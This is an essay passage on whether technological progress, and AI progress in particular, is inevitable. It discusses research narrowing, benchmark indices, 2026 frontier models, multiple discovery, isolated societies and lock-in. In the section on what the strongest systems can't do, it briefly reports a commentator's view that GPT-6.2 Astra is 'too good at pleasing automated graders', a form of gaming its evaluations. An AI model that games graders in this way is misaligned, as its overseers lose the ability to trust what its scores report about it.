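In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) sorted AI papers from a large preprint archive by topic. On two of their three measures, the diversity of topics rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, even in samples of equal size. Company researchers concentrated on language, vision and the hardware that deep learning needs, and did less work on symbolic methods or on AI's effects on society. Some leading American universities were among the institutions with the narrowest research, although those estimates were imprecise.

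Language models have since taken a much larger share. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five major AI conferences by keyword. They also tracked diffusion models, networks that generate images and other data by removing noise step by step.

| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Diffusion-model papers |
|---|---|---|---|
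| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 (under 4%) | about 128 (1.5%) |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 (8%) | about 757 (6%) |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 (19%) | about 2,101 (11%) |

Even in 2025, about four-fifths of the papers had no language-model keyword. Many of these papers did use deep networks, though, so AI researchers vary more in the problems they study than in the methods they use.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge. They found four warning signs in papers from 2017 to 2021 and tested them on the surges of 2023 to 2025. The signs flagged 63% of the topics that surged, but only 27% of the flagged topics went on to surge. Choosing at random would have been right 13.5% of the time. Someone might find better signs, but so far even people who study the field closely can't reliably predict where it will go in the next few years.

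Computer science as a whole has become more uniform too. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, comparing pairs from the same discipline by how often each paper used particular words and technical terms. Pairs of computer science papers became steadily more alike, though slightly more slowly after 2021, while physics and mathematics barely changed. They attribute the trend to computer scientists gathering around deep learning and generative AI. Some of it may also be due to computer science papers adopting a more standard layout over the same decade.

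Older approaches have lasted longer in some places than conference papers suggest. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), journal articles focus more on expert systems and fuzzy logic, while conference papers focus more on robotics and deep learning.

The hardware lottery could make the narrowing harder to reverse, now that companies design so many chips for AI. Hooker notes that capsule networks, a proposed improvement on standard vision networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, a way of generating text that existing hardware suits less well than it suits the transformer. Researchers could still encourage manufacturers to make new kinds of chip by writing software for those chips before they are widely available, as *First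 Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends.

### Do different abilities improve together?

If a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at law and programming too, it makes more sense to talk about general capability. Psychologists have studied the equivalent pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores that would account for the correlations. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's results.

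The pattern is even stronger in AI models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and one component accounted for 79% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

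Much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Similarly, spelling ability, long-jump distance and shoe size would be correlated among children aged five to fifteen because all three increase with age. Zhu therefore removed the part of each benchmark score that a model's release date could predict. In the three-factor analysis, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Abilities are still correlated, but less strongly than in the raw scores. Zhu also found that several factors usually predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than one factor did.

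Krakauer thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. The second figure comes from four models, too few to establish a trend.

A strong general factor doesn't necessarily mean models have one underlying ability. Companies train their models on similar internet text and try to improve them on all the well-known benchmarks. A company with more money and better engineers may do more work on everything.

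The best-known overall score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 benchmarks, so people can compare models that never took the same tests. The method, which Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out, comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

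1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 88%, and one 10 points below it about 12%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 after its release in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. By November, newer versions of both models had taken the top two places.

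The ECI is useful for measuring progress, but it can't show that AI has a single general ability, because Epoch's method assumes one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but difficult for AI, so no single ranking of difficulty works for both.

### What the strongest systems still can't do

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, with 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, with 60.

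These models can do some things that very few people can. In late November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A newsletter isn't enough to establish a result this important, but a correct proof would make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know.

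Ordinary work has turned out to be surprisingly difficult for AI models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index.

Reliability is part of the problem. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions like those that financial and policy analysts answer from spreadsheets and reports. It got 62.5% of them right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, this would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. About one answer in eleven would then be wrong, so someone would need to check the work.

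Another weakness is judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it is too good at pleasing automated graders. This is one commentator's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

Singularity forecasts depend most on whether AI can improve AI. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model that the company has classed as "High" for AI self-improvement. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 35% on a five-task test of independent AI research, the best score in September. AI already contributes to AI research, but the test results don't suggest that it could do all of it yet.

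Whether current AI models count as AGI depends on what people mean by "intellectual tasks". The strongest models match or beat most people on tasks with a clear question and a checkable answer, but they do worse when the job includes deciding what the question is.

### Are rival laboratories independent evidence?

Competing companies now reach similar results very quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that the lead on the ECI had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and typically lasted about seven weeks. The companies can look like separate experiments that found the same answer.

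The companies building general-purpose AI are far from independent of one another. Engineers move between them and read the same papers. Nearly all the companies use transformers, train on much of the same text and test their models on the same benchmarks. Once one company shows that a technique works, the others know what to try.

If n results have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. For five laboratories with a correlation of 0.8, that is 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but five successes could easily provide little more evidence than one.

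Chinese companies look like a better test, because American export controls have restricted their access to advanced chips. In April 2026, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimated that American companies had about ten times as much computing power but were only about seven months ahead. A determinist could see this as a sign that companies with very different resources will reach similar results.

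However, American officials accuse some Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This lets a follower acquire some abilities without discovering how to produce them. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside the company behind Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, knows how much of the model's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' own ideas. American officials also believe that the company trained it on advanced Nvidia chips. The seven-month gap is therefore better evidence of how fast AI techniques spread than of whether people would have discovered them independently.

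### Is AGI what AI researchers are aiming for?

Most AI researchers don't seem to want AGI to be their field's main goal. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published the report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel's survey had 475 respondents, 67% of whom worked in universities. Of the respondents, 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Most (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

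These respondents weren't hostile to AGI research, since 70% opposed halting it until people could fully control the results. They were also volunteers, so they may not represent the field. Their doubts about scaling date from early 2025, before much of the recent progress, though companies have since changed their training methods as well as using more computing power. The survey is better evidence about researchers' aims. A field can produce increasingly general systems even if most of its members have other priorities, as long as the richest companies want generality.

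Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that people use the term so differently that they only appear to agree about it. They also describe a "goal lottery", modelled on Hooker's hardware lottery, in which incentives and luck make a goal popular whether or not it has scientific or social merit. They recommend more specific goals, more varied goals and approaches, and a bigger say for people outside the field.

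A vague goal does make success hard to judge, but aiming for generality has also helped with specific problems. Neural machine translation was once a leading topic in language research, with its own models and experts. Research on it has stagnated at the field's main conference since 2022, while general language models have become very good translators. Researchers who had insisted on a specific goal might have missed this progress.

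If a goal can succeed by luck, it isn't built into the technology. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say openly that they want to build AGI, and their intention partly explains where AI is going. But it explains only the work of those companies and the people they fund, not computing as a whole.

### Many services or one general system?

Eric Drexler, who predicted the molecular assembler, expected AI to become superhuman without a single general system. His talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) began with the observation that AI comes from research and development, which consists of many fairly narrow tasks. Developers would automate these tasks one by one, and each improvement would speed up the rest. The result would be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that together could do any task, including creating new services.

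Drexler also distinguished the ability to learn from the ability to perform. A child learns quickly but can't do much, while an expert could stop learning and still solve difficult problems. He saw no reason a good learning method had to produce one system that could do everything. He asked what reward could train a single system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis, and doubted that learning everything under one objective was a coherent idea.

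He was largely wrong about this. A model trained on the single objective of predicting the next word learns a good deal about both chemistry and Greek, because both appear in its training text, although learning to play tennis takes more than text. Developers then improve the model with many separate tasks and rewards, which is closer to what he expected, but they usually apply them to one general model.

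His prediction about how people would use AI has held up better. Companies sell AI as a service that carries out limited jobs, and they increasingly offer different versions for different work. OpenAI has a version of Astra for lawyers and restricts a cybersecurity model to approved customers. Google DeepMind has a separate model for robots. Meta's cheap Muse Ember does repetitive work while a larger model plans. But the specialisation can be shallow. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to approved security and biology organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

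Drexler's account is an example of a fixed endpoint without a fixed path. He expected AI to surpass people at every task, whether developers built one general system or thousands of services. But he thought people could ask the services for options and keep the important decisions for themselves, so the two routes could lead to quite different societies.

### What would a law of technology predict?

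The success of general-purpose AI has at least three possible explanations. A law of technology could have brought computing here whatever people wanted. People could have chosen an approach that attracted enormous funding and worked. Or many different methods could have led to general-purpose AI, so that people were likely to find it. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

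| Explanation | If funding fell sharply for years | If researchers seriously backed other methods |
|---|---|---|
| A law of technology | Progress would continue at nearly the same rate | They would soon return to the present methods |
| A funded choice that paid off | Progress would slow a great deal, and might stop | They might get AI with different strengths, or none that is as general |
| A result that many routes would reach | General AI would arrive later | They would reach similar broad abilities |

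Nobody has observed a long fall in funding during the deep learning era, and the evidence from before it doesn't suggest that progress follows a law. Neural networks lacked suitable hardware for decades, and progress was slow until the games industry happened to provide it. Lack of resources still holds people back. In July 2026, Transformer reported that the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek had told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000.

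Some evidence suggests that other methods would work. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a language network that, unlike a transformer, doesn't compare every word with every other word. A version with about three billion weights matched transformers twice its size, so the transformer may be replaceable. But Mamba is still closely related to the transformer, since it is also a neural network that learns to predict text on GPUs. Nobody has built a comparably general system from more distant methods, such as logic programming or expert systems, but nobody has given those methods comparable computing power since deep learning became dominant.

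The strengths of today's AI fit quite well with the idea that its direction was a funded choice. AI companies have put great effort into mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and the results can be used for training. Models have improved greatly at both, and less at understanding what someone wants from a vague request. A determinist could reply that checkable problems are easier for any learning machine. If so, a company that spent as much on judgement as on mathematics should see much smaller gains in judgement.

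Fisher and Severini argue that people's disagreements about AGI come mainly from their views of technological history, and less from technical facts. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributes the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and calls himself "mildly depressed". Temperament may explain why the argument persists, but the predictions in the table don't depend on it. The law's predictions are the least supported, because progress in AI has visibly depended on chips and money, and researchers stayed with logic-based methods for decades until a product made for gamers gave them a good reason to switch.

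## Would technology take the same path if history were run again?

AI has only one history, so nobody can check what would have happened to neural networks without the games industry. Older technologies come a little closer to a test, because inventors have often worked on the same problem without knowing of each other, and some societies developed apart for thousands of years. If they kept arriving at the same inventions, a rerun of history might well produce those inventions again.

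In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that technology would take the same path if history were run again. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it, so they stand to gain if readers think automation is inevitable. They write that the "tech tree is discovered, not forged". The idea of a tech tree comes from strategy games, where it shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. *The Universal Tech Tree*, published in Asterisk, repeats a story that Sid Meier made the tree for his game *Civilization* after only cursory research, meaning to replace it with a real one, but found it too much fun to change.

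Barnett and his co-authors think that physics and economic incentives fix the real tree. Whatever people choose now, they will develop roughly the same technologies, in about the same order and form. This claims both a fixed path and a fixed endpoint. Their evidence is that separate inventors often make the same thing at the same time, and that isolated societies have made similar things. (They also argue that nobody can refuse a technology that gives its owners a large advantage, but that is about refusing inventions, not about making them.)

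### When several people invent the same thing

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Smelters still use this process. In 1937, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on almost the same telephone at the US patent office.

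These are examples of multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them and thought the list could be much longer, as Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* recounts. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes Ogburn and Thomas asking whether it wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

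The sociologist Robert Merton made the idea into a general theory. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. He called discoveries with only one discoverer singletons, and thought they were the exceptions that needed explaining. One of Merton's better arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, is that scientists constantly worry about who will be first. They would have little reason to worry if nobody else was close, so many singletons would probably have been multiple discoveries if the first publication hadn't stopped others from finishing.

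But multiples can also arise by chance. In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people reaching for a thousand apples on a tree. Some people get an apple to themselves, others reach for the same one, and many apples stay on the tree.

The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If possible inventions are all equally easy to find and have an average of m discoverers each, the probability that exactly k people find a particular one is

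e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

If possible inventions have an average of one discoverer each, 37% of them are never made, 37% are each made by exactly one person, and 26% are each made by two or more people. Multiples are then 42% of the inventions that are made. So a society could have a long list of multiples and still miss more than a third of the inventions within its reach.

| Average discoverers per possible invention | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Two or more people make it | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
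|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 95% |

The bottom row is roughly what a strict determinist needs. If people miss only one possible invention in a hundred, about 95% of the inventions they make should be multiples, or would have been if news of the first inventor's success had not stopped the others. Even a long list of multiples isn't enough to establish strict determinism, so Merton was right to make his claim about singletons.

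The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the chance model on the lists that sociologists had collected. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, he reports that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple, in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that discoveries are not probable enough to avoid "a large proportion of total failures", and that progress is largely indeterminate. A later study of 579 multiples found the most evidence for chance, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

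The formula fits most of Merton's own collection well. The collection has 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. For a thousand possible discoveries with an average of one discoverer each, the formula gives 184, 61 and 15. But it predicts only about four discoveries with five or more discoverers, and Merton had more than a dozen. Some discoveries are probably much easier to find than others, or have many more people looking for them.

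Nobody can list the inventions that were never made, so the estimate of 37% comes entirely from the model, including its assumption that all possible inventions are equally easy. Suppose there are also a thousand obscure possibilities, with an average of 0.1 discoverers each. They would add only about five cases to a list of some 260 multiples, too few for any historian to notice, but about 905 inventions that nobody makes. Lists of multiples are therefore very weak evidence of how much people have missed. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) points out the same gap in mathematics, where a sample of proofs cannot include the theorems that nobody has proved.

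### How replaceable is a typical inventor?

Ogburn, Thomas and Merton looked for multiples, so their lists can't show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that began with more complete records. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure they work out in a shared databank, usually before they publish. This let the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein see when separate teams had been working on the same protein, which happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar figure, about 2.5% of projects. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first suggest that the rate for patents is only about 0.02%.

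These rates are far lower than Merton's theory might suggest, but they leave out people who gave up when they heard the news and would otherwise have succeeded later. *Busses come in threes* offers a way to think about this. A second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before word of the first has spread. Suppose that an average of one other mathematician would find the proof in any ten years, and that news takes a year to spread. The chance of a duplicate within that year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. But if the first mathematician had never found the proof, the chance of somebody else finding it within ten years would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

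Clancy makes a similar calculation for ordinary research. If an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of occurring to someone else, the probability that nobody else will have published it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. Important ideas probably have a higher chance of being rediscovered because more people look for them. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If the annual chance for an important idea is 10%, the probability that nobody else finds it within 20 years falls to 12%.

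From this, Clancy concludes that the main trunk of science and technology is robust but the position of the branches and twigs is not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people have a reason to pursue them. This is a problem for determinists, since important inventions often build on work that didn't look important at the time.

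Wars that separate scientists are a crude way of running history again. When the First World War divided Europe's scientists, their journals took more than a year to reach the other side, and the share of citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. Clancy describes a comparison of scientific paper titles in which the two sides' research grew less alike with every year of the war. Isolation may not be the only reason, because governments also paid scientists to work on military problems.

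During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed some subjects that Americans hardly touched, partly because Andrei Kolmogorov had built a strong school in Moscow. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and nobody in America could help him. A Soviet mathematician then told him that people there had done a great deal of work on such problems. But Clancy also notes that the Soviet collapse had no obvious large effect on the quality of mathematics overall. The most important results may have already reached the other side, or each side may have found them independently.

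Even a perfect case of multiple discovery reruns only a very short stretch of history. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other's work, but both had learned European chemistry, and both could get electricity that dynamos had recently made much cheaper. Their success shows that cheap aluminium was within reach of a chemist in 1886, but not that the same chemistry and dynamos would have existed if the previous five centuries had gone differently.

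Inventions listed as the same can also differ in important ways. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* includes the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each invented and tried to patent in 1959. Kilby connected the parts of his circuit with fine wires, which would have made it very awkward to mass-produce. Noyce laid the metal connections directly onto the silicon, as chipmakers later did. Both men had the idea of putting a whole circuit on one piece of material, but only Noyce's version could lead to Moore's law.

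Barnett and his co-authors add that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But OpenAI was buying as much computing power as it could, so it would use new capacity quickly. Other inventions have taken much longer. The earliest clear European picture of a wheelbarrow dates from about the thirteenth century, more than 4,000 years after Europeans first had wheels and about a thousand years after the Chinese were using wheelbarrows.

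### Societies that developed apart

A better test would involve people who shared no scientific tradition. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and his co-authors point out that both peoples nevertheless had irrigated farms, cities built on grids, cotton cloth, currency, monumental stone buildings and the number zero. *Progression of the Inevitable* treats such parallels as one of three kinds of evidence that inventions would come in roughly the same order if history started again.

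The parallels are impressive, but the list contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. The Spanish got zero from India through Arab mathematicians, and they hadn't invented writing either. Eurasian societies had been borrowing from each other for millennia, so for many purposes they count as one case. The Americas are the best comparison, and the results there are mixed.

| Technology | Eurasia | The Americas before 1492 |
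|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Carts by about 3000 BC | Wheels on small clay animals in Mesoamerica, but no carts |
| Metals | Copper smelting by about 5000 BC, then bronze, and widespread iron after about 1200 BC | Andean goldwork by about 2000 BC, and later smelted copper and bronze, but no smelted iron |
| Writing | Mesopotamia by about 3200 BC and China by about 1200 BC | Mesoamerica by a few centuries BC, but knotted cords in the Andes |

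In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago focuses on the wheel. Mesoamericans understood it well enough to make wheeled figures, and the Maya built raised limestone roads, one more than sixty miles long and almost straight. Yet they carried everything on foot. The usual explanation is that they had no oxen or horses. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. He may underrate the difficulties, because a llama is much weaker than an ox and Inca roads often turned into staircases. But even if carts weren't worth the trouble, the example counts against a single path, because it shows that large states could do without a technology that most Eurasian states relied on.

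The Technium distinguishes the claim that someone will inevitably build an invention eventually from the claim that many people will inevitably use it. The wheel in Mesoamerica shows why this distinction matters, since people there built wheels but did not use them widely. A forecast that technology will transform society depends on the second claim.

Smiths in the Andes and in Eurasia separately learned to smelt copper and harden it into bronze, but people in the two regions pursued different aims with metal. The archaeologist Heather Lechtman found that Andean smiths cared especially about colour. They developed ways to treat an alloy so that only gold or silver remained at its surface. Eurasian rulers put much more of their metal into weapons and armour.

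People in Mesoamerica invented writing without any help from Eurasia, which is good evidence of convergence. But the Incas governed perhaps ten million people without writing. Their officials kept records on khipus, knotted cords on which a knot's type and position stood for a number. Scholars still debate whether some khipus also recorded stories. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that every large empire would need some means of keeping records, but not that they would all use writing.

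The order of inventions also varied. In the Near East, people farmed for thousands of years before they made pottery, but in China and Japan they made pottery for thousands of years before they farmed. The Maya had writing, zero and accurate astronomy while still cutting stone with stone tools, whereas in Mesopotamia metalworking came well before writing.

A determinist can reply that American societies were on their way to carts and iron but had less time. That might be true, since farming began later in much of the Americas, and the Spanish conquest ended their independent development. But as Drago says, the theory can't be tested if every missing invention is just late. He makes a similar point about the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device that used gears to calculate the positions of the sun and moon. As far as we know, nobody built anything as complex for more than a thousand years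 afterward. If an invention can be lost for that long, a society's position on the tech tree depends on more than what it once discovered.

Barnett and his co-authors also compare technology to evolution, which produced very similar camera-like eyes in octopuses and vertebrates. This is a fair example of convergence, but sight has evolved often and with more than one design. Insects, for example, see well enough for their purposes with compound eyes made of many small units.

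### Which societies count?

Matthijs Maas, who writes about the history and governance of technology, has collected premodern cases that don't fit a single path. *No True Scotland* mentions Cahokia, a powerful and hierarchical city near modern St Louis whose people had no writing system. Pacific islanders made stick charts to memorise how ocean swells bend around islands, whereas European sailors came to rely on compasses and paper charts. In Neolithic Britain, subsistence farmers with no known cities, kings or written records built Silbury Hill, a mound about as large as the smallest of the three main pyramids at Giza.

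Maas expects determinists to dismiss such cases by saying they weren't truly technological civilisations. He replies that this can make the argument circular, because if a society must have writing, metal, and stone monuments to count as a civilisation, then every civilisation has them by definition.

The problem is worse because stone outlasts wood, so part of the apparent convergence on stone monuments reflects what archaeologists can find. In the second century, the Kushan rulers of what is now Peshawar built a wooden tower at least 400 feet tall, which was struck by lightning several times and eventually burned down. In the Amazon, a Spanish priest saw huge wooden towns in the 1540s, and later historians long thought he had invented them.

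A more serious reply is that modern economies are different. Maas quotes Heilbroner, who came to think that technical change before capitalism was more contingent because no "economic force field" guided it. Competing firms do search more systematically than ancient craftsmen did. But a determinist who takes this view can't cite the Aztecs as evidence, because it would be inconsistent to count premodern societies only when their inventions match.

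Stick charts are one of Maas's weaker cases, because they respond to an ocean with few landmarks and many islands, and a determinist might expect anyone living there to make them. Cahokia is a stronger case, because record-keeping would have been useful to its rulers, yet they managed without writing. Maas's cases show that societies could meet similar needs in quite different ways, but they can't show that an industrial society would have as much freedom.

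### How early luck can last

In the 1980s, the economist Brian Arthur showed how a modern market could also settle on different technologies if history ran again. He started from increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. A popular machine has more repair shops, cheaper spare parts and more people who know how to use it. The outcome can then depend on early events that could have gone otherwise, which is called path dependence.

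In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. For example, getting the preferred technology might be worth 10 points, and each existing user might add one point to a technology's value. At first, everyone chooses the technology they prefer. Eventually, chance puts one technology ahead by 11 users. If that is A, people who prefer B now also choose A, because the extra users are worth more to them than their preference. From then on, A gains every new user. The order in which people arrived decided the result, even though neither technology was better at the start and nobody made a mistake.

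An even simpler model is an urn that starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever.

After two draws, the urn contains four balls. The chance that both draws were red is ½ × ⅔, or one third. The chance that both were white is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. So the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls. After any number of draws, all the possible numbers of red balls are equally likely.

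The shares always settle, because each new ball matters less than the one before. Once the urn contains 1,000 balls, another draw changes the share of red by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But before the first draw, the share is as likely to settle near 10% as near 50% or 90%. No law requires a particular share, though someone who saw only one urn stay almost exactly 80% red after thousands of draws might look for one. A stable result in one history is not evidence that other histories would have the same result.

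Quality can change this. Suppose each red draw adds two red balls, while each white draw still adds one white. Red's share then approaches 100% in every run, even if white is drawn more often early on. The best case for determinism is therefore a technology whose quality keeps attracting more users, so that its advantage compounds and early luck eventually stops mattering. Luck still matters when the advantage is only a head start: an urn that starts with two red balls and one white, and otherwise follows the original rule, ends up with a white majority a quarter of the time.

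Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a well-documented example of lock-in. George Stephenson adopted a gauge of about 4 feet 8 inches from colliery wagonways in north-east England and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Engineers who bought his locomotives or wanted to connect to his lines copied it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a gauge of just over seven feet for the Great Western Railway. In 1846 a royal commission found that Brunel's trains were faster, but it recommended Stephenson's gauge, which already had far more track. The Great Western finished converting its lines in 1892. Russia, Spain and India each settled early on a wider gauge than Stephenson's, and most of their main lines still use it.

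The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that people exaggerate the harm from lock-in. They became known for challenging the story that the QWERTY keyboard survived only because typists had already learned it, even though August Dvorak's layout was much better. They found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was weak and that some of it came from tests in which Dvorak was involved. They argue that inefficient lock-in is rare, because anyone who sees a much better alternative can make money by helping people switch.

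Railways provide some support for them too. In 1886, companies in the American South changed more than 11,000 miles of track from a five-foot gauge to nearly the northern one, and did most of the work in two days. Once the benefit was large and the companies had agreed on a date, the old gauge didn't keep them locked in. A change of keyboard would be much harder to coordinate because it would involve millions of separate owners.

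But Liebowitz and Margolis are arguing about waste, not about whether history would repeat itself. They accept that early events can decide between alternatives that are about equally good. A world where all railways used a five-foot gauge might be just as rich as this one, and it would still show that technology can take more than one form. If they are right, competition removes much worse technologies, and early events determine which of the rest prevail. Hooker's hardware lottery may be a similar feedback in AI.

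### Which parts would repeat?

Dependencies between inventions are the part of technological history most likely to recur if history were run again. Nobody can make a telescope without lenses or run electric lights without electricity. Barnett et al. and Heilbroner are right about this.

Even when some inventions depend on others, they can appear in many orders. Lenses must come before telescopes, and a supply of electricity before electric lights, but these four things can still appear in six of the 24 orders that would be possible without constraints. With ten such pairs, there are 20! ÷ 2¹⁰ possible orders, or more than two quadrillion. The order is completely fixed only if each invention needs the one before it. Real inventions have several prerequisites, which can often be met in more than one way. The histories of pottery, metal and writing are what one would expect if these dependencies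 form a tree with many branches rather than a single chain.

A fixed endpoint is more plausible, as long as it means a broad capability that many people want. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, expects a rerun to change the timing, sequence and details of technology a great deal, but suspects the major paradigms would eventually appear. Separate inventors may find the same combinations of components if only a few are useful and inventors can recognise them, even though a thousand components can form more than 166 million groups of three. The laws of nature are also the same wherever people start, so a society that studied magnets and moving wires for any reason would have a good chance of discovering how to generate electricity.

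Even if an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about can matter as much as the outcome itself. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author is a self-described technological determinist, replies to Mechanize with the history of the British Empire. Britain was probably too small to rule distant colonies forever. Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, but when India became independent, millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. A prediction that independence was coming anyway would have been of little use to someone living in India in 1947.

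Judging by the past, AI that surpasses people would be more likely to appear in a rerun of history than the molecular assembler. Many people want machines that can do intellectual work, and they have tried to build them with logic, statistics and neural networks, so if they missed one method they might find another. Far fewer people have looked for a way to build the assembler. In the Poisson model, a possible invention with an average of 0.1 discoverers has about a 10% chance of being made. Nobody knows the right figure for the assembler, but it could be low even if the assembler is physically possible.

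## Can societies turn away from a technology that gives its owners an advantage?

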